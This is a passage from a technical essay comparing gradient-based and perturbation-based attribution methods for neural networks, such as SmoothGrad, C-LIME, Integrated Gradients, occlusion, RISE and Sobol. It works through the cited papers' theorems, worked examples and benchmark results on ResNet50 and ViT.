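$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose the person has 100,000 dollars in $x_1$ and 1,000 dollars in $x_2$. The plain gradient is $(1.05,\ 10)$, which is much larger for $x_2$, while Gradient×Input is $(105{,}000,\ 10{,}000)$, which is much larger for $x_1$. The person needs the gradient to decide where to invest the next dollar, but Gradient×Input to see where the predicted 115,000 dollars comes from.

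This disagreement does not depend on how much access a user has to the model. A user who can only send queries can get the gradient by adding one dollar to each investment in turn, and the Gradient×Input scores by setting each investment to zero in turn.

According to the view that attribution methods answer different questions, most disagreement between them arises because they measure different quantities. Every method has a neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs it takes into account. Many also have a baseline, and each has some rule for sharing credit among features that act together. These settings determine what the scores measure, so methods with different settings should be expected to give different scores, and those scores do not contradict each other. The view also implies that a perturbation-based method and a gradient-based method with matching settings should agree,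 which can be tested.

### A gradient-based and a perturbation-based method that agree

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that this happens for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME that they call C-LIME, for Continuous LIME. Both start from noisy copies $a$ of the input $x$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over the copies. C-LIME only queries the model at each copy, then fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares and uses its coefficients as the scores. With enough copies, both methods arrive at the same scores:

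$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] \;=\; \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

The left side is the expected value of SmoothGrad, and the right side is the expected value of C-LIME. If the noise is independent between features and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for each, the score of feature $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$. A feature therefore scores highly if the output tends to rise when noise pushes that feature up.

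In the proof, Agarwal and colleagues set the derivative of C-LIME's squared error to zero, which gives $\Sigma w = \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$ for the coefficients $w$. This is the usual formula for a regression slope, extended to several features. For SmoothGrad, they use Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, which gives $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. Multiplying both equations by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shows that the two sets of scores are equal.

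With a single feature, Stein's lemma follows from integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $p'(a) = -\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$, so

$$\int f'(a)\,p(a)\,da \;=\; -\int f(a)\,p'(a)\,da \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (a-x)\,f(a)\,p(a)\,da$$

The integral on the left is the average derivative, and the expression on the right is the covariance divided by $\sigma^2$. The shape of the Gaussian makes it possible to recover the average derivative from outputs alone.

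The function $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$ shows how much the scores depend on the noise. At the input $(1,1,1)$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 in noisy copies where $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1, and 0 in the others. The expected score of $x_1$ is therefore the probability that $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1 in a noisy copy, which is $\Phi\bigl(-1/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By symmetry, $x_2$ has the same expected score, and the score of $x_3$ is always 0.3.

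| Noise $\sigma$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$, each | $x_3$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.3 | $x_3$ |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.3 | $x_3$ |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.3 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |

With very little noise, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give the plain gradient, $(0, 0, 0.3)$. As the noise grows, both approach $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$, the same scores that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give. The top feature changes near $\sigma = 1.35$ for both methods. On this function, changing the noise within one method can therefore change the attributions more than switching from gradients to queries.

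Agarwal and colleagues also checked the result on small neural networks trained on simulated data, 15 financial measures of Polish companies, and records of online shopping sessions. With $\sigma = 1$, the average gap between the two sets of scores shrank as the number of noisy copies grew. The methods had converged by about 100 copies, far fewer than the paper's theoretical bounds require. The researchers also proved that if a model's gradient has an upper limit, a small change to the input can change the expected SmoothGrad scores only slightly. Because of the equality, the same holds for C-LIME.

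### Where the equality stops

The equality does not cover LIME as most people use it. C-LIME adds noise to continuous features, while LIME removes superpixels from images or words from text. For tabular data, LIME's default implementation first bins continuous values. C-LIME also omits LIME's distance weights and its cap on the number of features. Agarwal and colleagues removed the categorical features from their two real datasets because the theorem assumes continuous ones.

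The theorem also requires that the model's output have no jumps. The paper states it for any function, but the integration by parts fails if the output jumps. Suppose a model returns 1 when its single feature exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and we explain it at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$. SmoothGrad returns 0 because the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. C-LIME returns about 0.48 because copies with higher values are more likely to produce a 1. Ordinary neural networks meet the condition because their scores are continuous, but random forests and label-only interfaces do not, so the choice between gradients and queries affects their attributions.

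### Eight methods as local approximations

Agarwal and colleagues linked two methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the idea to eight. They treat each method as a way of approximating the model $f$ with a linear model $g$ near one input, a task they call local function approximation:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

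Here $\xi$ is a random alteration to the input $x$, and its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ at the altered input. The coefficients of the best-fitting $g$ are the attribution scores. The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhood and loss:

| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
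| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Plain gradient | adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient×Input | multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | sets random features to zero, weighted by closeness | outputs |
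| KernelSHAP | sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | sets one feature to zero | the drop in output |

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so matching gradients means finding the one vector that is closest on average to all the gradients in the neighbourhood, which is their mean. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients averages them over the line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients also multiplies each entry by $x_i$, because its alteration multiplies the input instead of adding to it.

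In this scheme, a loss that matches gradients requires gradient access, while one that matches outputs requires only queries. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same neighbourhood and differ only in the loss, yet they converge to the same scores. LIME and C-LIME both match outputs but use different neighbourhoods.

Han and colleagues tested this on World Health Organization data about life expectancy, which has 20 continuous features. They compared explanations of 100 predictions from a neural network with three hidden layers. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar scores. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input formed another cluster, although the first three need only queries to the model and the last two need its gradients. Krishna and colleagues had found the same split among the gradient-based methods on COMPAS. Ordinary LIME and SmoothGrad fell into different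 clusters, which confirms that they can disagree even on continuous data, where C-LIME would match SmoothGrad.

The methods fit the shared framework less neatly than its single formula suggests. Han and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's original form is not true function approximation, because it uses a function of binary inputs to approximate a function of continuous inputs. Occlusion fits only if the linear model approximates drops in the output rather than the output itself. DeepLIFT falls outside the framework because two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores. The framework therefore cannot explain why Neely and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely on one network and hardly at all on another.

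### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. The theorem states that however well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ somewhere in another.

The proof starts with any linear explanation and the input where it fits the model worst. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to that point. The explanation's error at the far end is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because even the best linear model has an error that large somewhere.

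For the three-feature function, with every feature between 0 and 1, the linear model with the smallest maximum error is $0.25 + 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$. It is off by 0.25 when $x_1 + x_2$ is 0, 1 or 2. The plain gradient at $(1,1,1)$ corresponds to the linear model $1 + 0.3\,x_3$, which is exact near the input but gives 1 at the baseline, where the function gives 0. The scores $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$, used as a linear model with no intercept, are right at both the input and the baseline but wrong at points in between. For example, they give 0.8 instead of 1.3 when only $x_2$ is missing.

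The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and the proof constructs one around a worst-case point. That neighbourhood may contain inputs no user would ask about. The theorem also doesn't imply that all methods are equally good in the neighbourhood a user cares about, or establish how much two particular methods will disagree on real data.

Han and colleagues also found experimentally that the choice of neighbourhood changed which methods did best. For each explanation, they altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change indicating a better explanation. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did best, whereas SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best under added Gaussian noise. This supports the view, but it also means that a test can favour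 a method by altering inputs in the same way as the method does.

### Removing features together

Ancona and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what a list of scores should predict. They define a property called Sensitivity-$n$. A method has it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores add up to the drop in output when all of those features go to zero together:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = 0]})$$

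With $n = 1$, this property is the definition of occlusion. With $n$ equal to the total number of features, it is completeness with a zero baseline, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. Scores that had the property for every $n$ would correctly predict the effect of removing any set of features.

The three-feature function shows why such a list may not exist. Sensitivity-1 requires $x_1$ and $x_2$ to score 0 each, as they do under occlusion. Sensitivity-2 requires their scores to add up to 1, the drop from removing both, so no pair of scores can meet both requirements.

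Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a related method all satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same scores. Their proof assumes that any non-linear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is a counterexample. It is non-linear, but its features do not interact, and both occlusion and Integrated Gradients satisfy the property for every $n$. Gradient×Input fails because it gives $2x_i^2$ instead of $x_i^2$. Interaction between features, rather than curvature alone, therefore prevents occlusion and Integrated Gradients from satisfying the property.

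Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method satisfied the property on trained networks. They removed random sets of features of various sizes and correlated the resulting drop in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. Occlusion scores predicted the effect of removing one feature perfectly, by definition, but the correlation fell as the sets grew. They recommend Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for capturing the effects of many features together.

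They saw the same pattern when they explained how a network recognised a handwritten zero. Occlusion gave little weight to the empty middle of the digit, while Integrated Gradients gave it a lot. Deleting pixels in the order of the occlusion scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Each method was better at the task that matched its settings.

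The disagreement disappeared when a trained model behaved almost linearly. On IMDB film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent scores for a shallow network in which each word contributed nearly independently of the others. An LSTM trained on the same reviews had the same accuracy, 87.3 per cent, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT no longer agreed closely on it. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on how a model combines its features.

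### Sharing credit and choosing a baseline

Methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline and the same features. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, which already divided Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value, counts the wearable pairs in a box with one left shoe and three right shoes. With an empty box as the baseline, occlusion adds a third answer:

| Method | Left shoes | Right shoes | Sum |
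|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients credits only the scarcer kind of shoe, and the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Occlusion removes one kind at a time from the full box. Either removal destroys the only pair, so both kinds get full credit and the scores add up to more than the number of pairs.

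None of the three is wrong about the function. The Integrated Gradients attributions are a reason to buy left shoes when restocking the box, and the occlusion attributions are a reason to protect both kinds from theft.

The baseline can affect attributions as much as the credit rule does. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives $(0,1)$, because only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input.

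### Conditions for a meaningful comparison

If differences in settings are enough to produce disagreement, then comparing methods says little about the model unless the settings match. Sarpong and Commey turn this into a principle. They hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share four things:

- the value function, which is the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are present, such as filling the gaps with a fixed baseline or averaging over the data
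- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs

They also propose a procedure for investigating a disagreement. The investigator first checks that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines. Next, the investigator reruns each method with more computation, such as more samples, to see how much of the gap is approximation error. Investigators should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks.

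Much of the disagreement in published studies would fail these checks. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, whose agreement would be surprising because they compute different quantities. A comparison of the two families on Krishna and colleagues' image results would fail at the first step, because superpixels and pixels are different features.

The procedure is sensible, but the principle is too strict. Taken literally, it would rule out learning anything from comparing occlusion with Integrated Gradients, because occlusion changes one feature at a time while Integrated Gradients moves all of them along a path. But the settings differ in a known way, so the comparison can still reveal something about the model. With the same baseline, these two methods and the Shapley value must agree on any function whose features do not interact. When they disagree by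 more than approximation error, as they do for the shoes, the model must contain an interaction.

### Which question to ask

Users can object that they asked one question and received several answers. A person refused a loan wants to know why, and has no opinion about noise levels or paths. Saying that every method correctly answers its own question does not help unless someone can also say which method answers that person's question. The view also makes it easy to excuse any method, since a defender can always attribute an awkward result to different settings. So far, the view gives practitioners who settle disagreements by personal preference no better way to do so.

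Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing a method, which they call model recovery. If the model being explained is simple enough to serve as an explanation, such as a linear model, the method should return that model exactly. On a linear model with continuous features, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and C-LIME pass because they return the coefficients. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value.

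For continuous features, Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add noise, or versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input that leave out the multiplication. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. They found none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values, and suggest designing a new one. The advice for continuous features can be followed without access to gradients, because C-LIME needs only queries to the model.

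They use a periodic function to support their warning about removing features from continuous data. For $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$, the output is 0 both at the input $x = 1$ and when the feature is set to zero. Occlusion therefore assigns the feature an attribution of zero, although the output changes at almost every value in between and the gradient at $x = 1$ is $-\pi$.

Model recovery rules out some methods, but it depends on a prior choice about what an explanation is for. In the investment example, the plain gradient passes because it returns 1.05 and 10, while Gradient×Input fails even though it correctly shows that most of the money comes from $x_1$. Ancona and colleagues instead hold that an explanation should usually describe the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline, and that gradients at the input are suited to finding small changes that alter the output. Both papers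 accept that methods pursue different goals, but they would lead the same user to different methods.

Han and colleagues also leave the user to decide which neighbourhood suits the situation, once the type of data has narrowed the choice. This works when the user has a particular change in mind. If a loan applicant asks how a small rise in income would affect their score, either the gradient or a single extra query will give the answer. But an applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan hasn't specified a change. The bank must then decide whether to compare them with someone who has no income, with the average applicant or with a similar applicant who got the loan, and nothing in the model determines which comparison is right.

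## The view that queries show more faithfully what a model uses

People who think queries are more faithful value perturbation-based methods for their directness. A bank that has chosen a comparison can make it with one query. If the score for "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when a grey patch covers the animal's head, the output depends on that part of the picture, and anyone can repeat the query to check. A derivative describes the model's response to a change too small to see. People who ask why a model recognised a dog are rarely asking about such a change, and the response may depend more on the network's architecture than on anything the network learned.

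Test results support this view too. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, reported that their query method outperformed existing methods on automatic tests that remove or add pixels. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found the same pattern. They argue that methods with less access to the model do better because gradients contain noise, which they think a filter can remove.

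### Small ripples and large derivatives

An invented function of two neighbouring pixels, each with brightness from 0 to 1, shows how a derivative can mislead:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\,\sin\bigl(1000\,(x_1 - x_2)\bigr)$$

The sine term is a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01. But its derivative is large, because the ripple is so rapid. With the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, the scores are:

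| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.008 | 0.992 |
| Shapley value | 1.008 | 0.992 |
| Plain gradient | 11 | −9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11 | −9 |
| SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients does no better than the plain gradient here. The two pixels stay equal along the whole path from the baseline, so the ripple's derivative is at its maximum at every step. The scores still sum to 2, as completeness requires, so scores can satisfy completeness and still be individually wrong in this way. SmoothGrad averages the ripple away, though with 50 noisy copies its scores would typically still be off by about 1.

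The plain gradient is accurate for very small changes. If $x_1$ falls by 0.0005, the output falls by 0.0053, close to the predicted 0.0055. But the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can represent is 1/255. Darkening $x_1$ by that much raises the output by 0.003, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.043.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2024), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-Based Explanation Methods*, make the general argument by treating a model's output as a sum of waves in the pixel values. The derivative of $\sin(kx)$ is $k\cos(kx)$, so taking a gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency $k$, which amplifies high-frequency waves the most. Averaging over Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ multiplies each wave by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which suppresses high-frequency waves the most. SmoothGrad does both, so it gives the most weight to waves with a frequency near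 $1/\sigma$. Changing the noise width therefore changes which part of the model's behaviour the heatmap shows.

### RISE and Sobol

RISE removes many parts of an image at once. It draws a coarse random mask, enlarges it to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. After many such queries, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x \odot M)\,M_i\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}$$

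where $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out that if the mask contains only ones and zeros, this is the average output over the masks that keep the pixel.

The Sobol method comes from Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. It also uses random masks, but it scores a region by how much the output varies because of it:

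$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f_x(M) \mid M_{-i}\bigr)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f_x(M)\bigr)}$$

$M_{-i}$ stands for the mask values of all the other regions. The numerator is the variance of the output when only region $i$ changes, averaged over the possible settings of the others. Variance is never negative, so Sobol scores cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

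These methods improve on occlusion for the film-review function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$. If each mask keeps each word with probability one half, RISE gives $(1.15, 1.15, 1.05)$ and Sobol gives about $(0.60, 0.60, 0.11)$. Both rank "awful" and "dreadful" above "slow", whereas occlusion ranks them below it. RISE scores are meaningful only relative to one another, since a word with no effect would score 0.9, the average output over all masks.

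### The comparison on ResNet50

Muzellec and colleagues compared these methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 1,280 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. The deletion test removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and tracks the probability the model gives to the class. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so a larger difference is better.

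| Method | Access | Faithfulness | After filtering | Seconds per 100 images, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Gradient×Input | gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| SmoothGrad | gradient | 0.23 | 0.37 | 47 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 0.24 | 0.31 | 43 |
| VarGrad | gradient | 0.36 | 0.35 | 42 |
| SquareGrad | gradient | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42 |
| Occlusion | query | 0.20 | – | 368 |
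| HSIC | query | 0.33 | – | 456 |
| Sobol | query | 0.34 | – | 578 |
| RISE | query | 0.41 | – | 626 |

HSIC, another query method, measures the statistical dependence between the masks and the output. RISE scored highest, and RISE, Sobol and HSIC all clearly beat the four best-known gradient-based methods. Chance in the choice of photographs cannot explain these gaps, because the standard deviation between images was at most 0.07, which gives an average over 1,280 images a standard error of at most about 0.002.

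But using queries is not enough for a high score. Occlusion only ties with Gradient×Input, and its score is lower, at 0.17, in the appendix to the same paper. Muzellec and colleagues say occlusion is weak because it can't capture how regions act together.

Two gradient-based methods, VarGrad and SquareGrad, also beat Sobol without any filtering. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over noisy copies of the image, while VarGrad takes their variance and SquareGrad averages their squares. The SquareGrad score therefore equals the VarGrad score plus the square of the SmoothGrad score. In the two-pixel example, SquareGrad gives each pixel about 51, of which 50 comes from the ripple. The high scores of VarGrad and SquareGrad suggest that the gradient's rapid variation is strongest in places that matter to the network, even where its sign is uninformative. If the variation were pure noise, methods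 that measure its size should do badly.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Muzellec and colleagues report a second measure, μFidelity, which correlates scores with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, the same approach Ancona and colleagues used. Sobol and HSIC score highest on it, at 0.47, but RISE scores lowest of any method, at 0.34, below the plain gradient's 0.40. This is partly because μFidelity gives higher scores to scattered maps. Random maps with scattered pixels scored 0.31, while random maps with a single smooth blob scored 0.14. On insertion minus deletion, both kinds scored close to zero.

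### Where the noise comes from

To measure fine detail, Muzellec and colleagues split the heatmaps for 1,000 images into waves across the picture, from broad to fine. Heatmaps from gradient-based methods contained more fine waves than those from query methods. The gradients themselves also contained more fine waves, so the researchers looked for the source inside the network.

They traced much of it to max-pooling, a step that shrinks the network's internal image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. A small change to any other value has no effect, so the derivative passes back to the largest value and is zero for the rest. With two-by-two windows, one position in four receives the whole derivative, whereas average-pooling would give each position a quarter of it.

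Striding can produce a similar pattern. A layer with a stride of 2 computes its output at every second position. If each output uses three neighbouring inputs, every other input contributes to two outputs and the rest to one, which leaves a checkerboard in the gradient.

Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50, layer by layer. The share of fine waves jumped at the steps where the network shrinks its internal image and stayed fairly stable between them. An untrained ResNet50 showed similar jumps, which is evidence that the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the fine waves became much weaker, though some remained. They found similar results in VGG16, an older classifier. There, max-pooling added less to the fine waves with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, but raising the stride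 from 2 to 4 made little difference.

### Filtering the gradient

If the gradient's fine detail is an artefact, removing it should make gradient-based methods more faithful. Muzellec and colleagues built a filter called FORGrad that removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. The best cut-off differs between networks and methods. In one example with Gradient×Input, it was about 10 cycles across the image, which leaves only broad patches.

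The filter raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.23 to 0.37, above Sobol and close to RISE. Filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds for 100 images, compared with 626 for RISE. The plain gradient rose from 0.18 to 0.28, but VarGrad and SquareGrad, which already scored well, did not improve. Filtering SmoothGrad's finished heatmap instead of the gradient raised its score to 0.32, which is most of the improvement.

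Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise insertion minus deletion on 1,280 images, then reported the same score on 1,280 others. Separate images guard against overfitting to the tuning images, but the filter still had the advantage of being tuned to the score used to compare the methods. A fairer comparison would also tune the size of RISE's masks.

They also combined faithfulness, μFidelity and stability under small changes to the image into one score, and they describe a notable shift in the rankings after filtering. On ResNet50, however, the same four gradient-based methods took the top four places before and after filtering. RISE's combined score is 0.20, compared with 0.82 for VarGrad, mainly because RISE's maps change much more when the image changes slightly.

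### A different baseline and newer networks

The insertion and deletion tests also need a baseline, and Muzellec and colleagues repeated them with random noise in place of zero. They ran the original comparison on two newer designs as well. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network, and ViT, the Vision Transformer, processes an image as a sequence of patches. Without filtering, the faithfulness scores were:

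| Method | ResNet50, zero baseline | ResNet50, noise baseline | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| HSIC | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
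| Sobol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The results with the noise baseline support this view best. RISE, Sobol and HSIC stay above 0.3, while VarGrad and SquareGrad lose more than half their scores. A mismatch between a method's baseline and the test's can't fully explain this difference, because RISE also sets missing pixels to zero and its score drops far less.

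Filtered gradients also score lower than query methods with the noise baseline, which cuts filtered SmoothGrad's score from 0.37 to 0.21. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the baseline doesn't change the filter's effectiveness. The filter does still improve most scores, but the claim that filtered gradients rival query methods looks much weaker. The best filtered method is probably guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes derivatives back through the network and scores 0.32. The paper lists a higher score, 0.35, for filtered Gradient×Input, but the insertion and deletion scores it reports for that method, 0.33 and 0.11, give 0.22.

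On the newer networks, the query methods' lead shrinks. All the scores on ConvNeXt are low, and Integrated Gradients comes within 0.02 of RISE. The filter lowers the Integrated Gradients score there from 0.11 to 0.07, so a cut-off that suits one set of images does not always suit another. On ViT, unfiltered Integrated Gradients beats RISE and Sobol and trails HSIC by 0.01. Filtering raises its score to 0.21, the highest on that network. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that ViT benefits less from filtering because it has no max-pooling and its gradients are smoother. The large advantage of queries on ResNet50 may therefore result as much from that network's design as from the difference between the two kinds of access.

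### Whether the fine detail is really noise

Muzellec and colleagues offer a direct test of whether the fine detail carries information. For a small alteration $\varepsilon$, the gradient predicts the new output:

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

They replaced the gradient with filtered versions and measured how much worse the predictions became. Even heavy filtering increased the error only a little, while shuffling the gradient or setting it to zero increased it far more. They infer that the gradient's fine detail is uninformative.

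That inference depends on which alterations are tested. Filtering the two-pixel gradient $(11, -9)$ by averaging the neighbours gives $(1, 1)$. The filtered gradient predicts the effect of brightening both pixels equally, but it predicts no change when one brightens and the other darkens by the same amount, which is when the ripple acts. A fair test of fine detail would have to include alterations that differ between neighbouring pixels.

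*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that a grainy gradient shows that the network relies on fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels. It therefore rejects the word "noise" and argues that smoothing the map hides this reliance. The paper focuses on the ReLU, a common building block that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. It compares trained networks that were identical except that some used a ReLU with a rounded corner. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, rounding the corner cut the average frequency of the waves in the plain gradient from 0.390 to 0.202 in the paper's units.

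The explanation gap is the difference in average frequency between the plain gradient and another method's map. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.104 on the ordinary Imagenette network and 0.005 on the rounded one. On larger pretrained models, it was 0.017 for ResNet50 and 0.001 for ViT-B/16, a standard version of ViT. The smaller gap for ViT-B/16 fits the weaker effect of filtering on ViT.

The explanation gap cannot show whether gradients are faithful, because the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. But their argument exposes a weakness in the case for filtering. In a network with max-pooling, small changes to any value except the largest do not affect the output, so a pattern that comes from the architecture can still be part of what the network computes. Whether to filter it out depends on the size of the change a user cares about. For changes as large as removing an object, the fine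 detail of the gradient is a poor guide even if it is accurate.

### RISE as a smoothed gradient

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour question whether the two kinds of method differ as much as the view suggests. Writing $\tilde{x}$ for the masked image, they split the quantity that RISE averages into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[M_i\,f(\tilde{x})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[M_i\,\bigl(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\bigr)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[M_i]\,f(x)$$

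If every pixel is equally likely to stay unmasked, the last term is the same for all of them and does not affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted average of changes in the output, which they treat as a scaled estimate of the gradient over large steps. The coarse masks then act as a filter, because all the pixels in a patch tend to be masked together. On this account, RISE's maps are clean because of its low resolution, and a finer version would need far more queries.

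They tested gradient-based methods against RISE on 10,000 ImageNet images with ViT-B/16, removing or adding single pixels. They present the results as a check on their theory and not as a ranking of methods, but the results bear on the view:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.412 | 0.298 | 0.114 |
| Occlusion | 0.384 | 0.331 | 0.053 |
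| SmoothGrad | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients, squared derivatives | 0.401 | 0.186 | 0.215 |
| SmoothGrad, squared derivatives, noise chosen per image | 0.412 | 0.170 | 0.242 |

RISE beats ordinary SmoothGrad but loses to the version that squares the derivatives. The rule for choosing the noise does not use the insertion or deletion scores, so the squared version did not have FORGrad's tuning advantage.

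Their theory does not explain why squaring helps. They claim that noise filters fast waves out of squared derivatives as it does out of ordinary derivatives, but squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel. In the two-pixel example, SquareGrad's scores stay near 51 however much noise it adds, whereas their formula implies that the ripple's contribution disappears.

RISE's advantage over ordinary SmoothGrad on ViT-B/16 comes entirely from insertion, since SmoothGrad has the better deletion score. With the noise baseline on ResNet50, RISE and the plain gradient have almost equal deletion scores (0.07 and 0.08), but RISE has a much higher insertion score (0.41 against 0.27). In both comparisons, RISE is much better at finding a region that is enough for the network to recognise the object, but has little or no advantage at finding the pixels whose removal lowers the class score most. Muzellec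 and colleagues themselves suggest that query methods may do well partly because they resemble the tests.

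## The view that gradients show more for the same effort

RISE took nearly 800 times as long as the plain gradient to explain photographs on ResNet50. Much of that difference arises because a query to the model returns one number, the score for the altered input, while a gradient call returns a derivative for every input feature, or 150,528 numbers for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. People who favour gradients accept that queries could in principle reveal the same things, but they argue that with a realistic number of calls, a query method's scores will be either noisy or coarse.

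### What one call returns

A neural network computes its score layer by layer, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplication by a matrix of weights. To get the gradient, a program works backwards from the score to the input, multiplying by the transpose of each matrix in turn. A transposed matrix has as many entries as the original, so the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Together, the two passes take roughly as much computation as two or three queries, whether the input has ten features or a hundred thousand.

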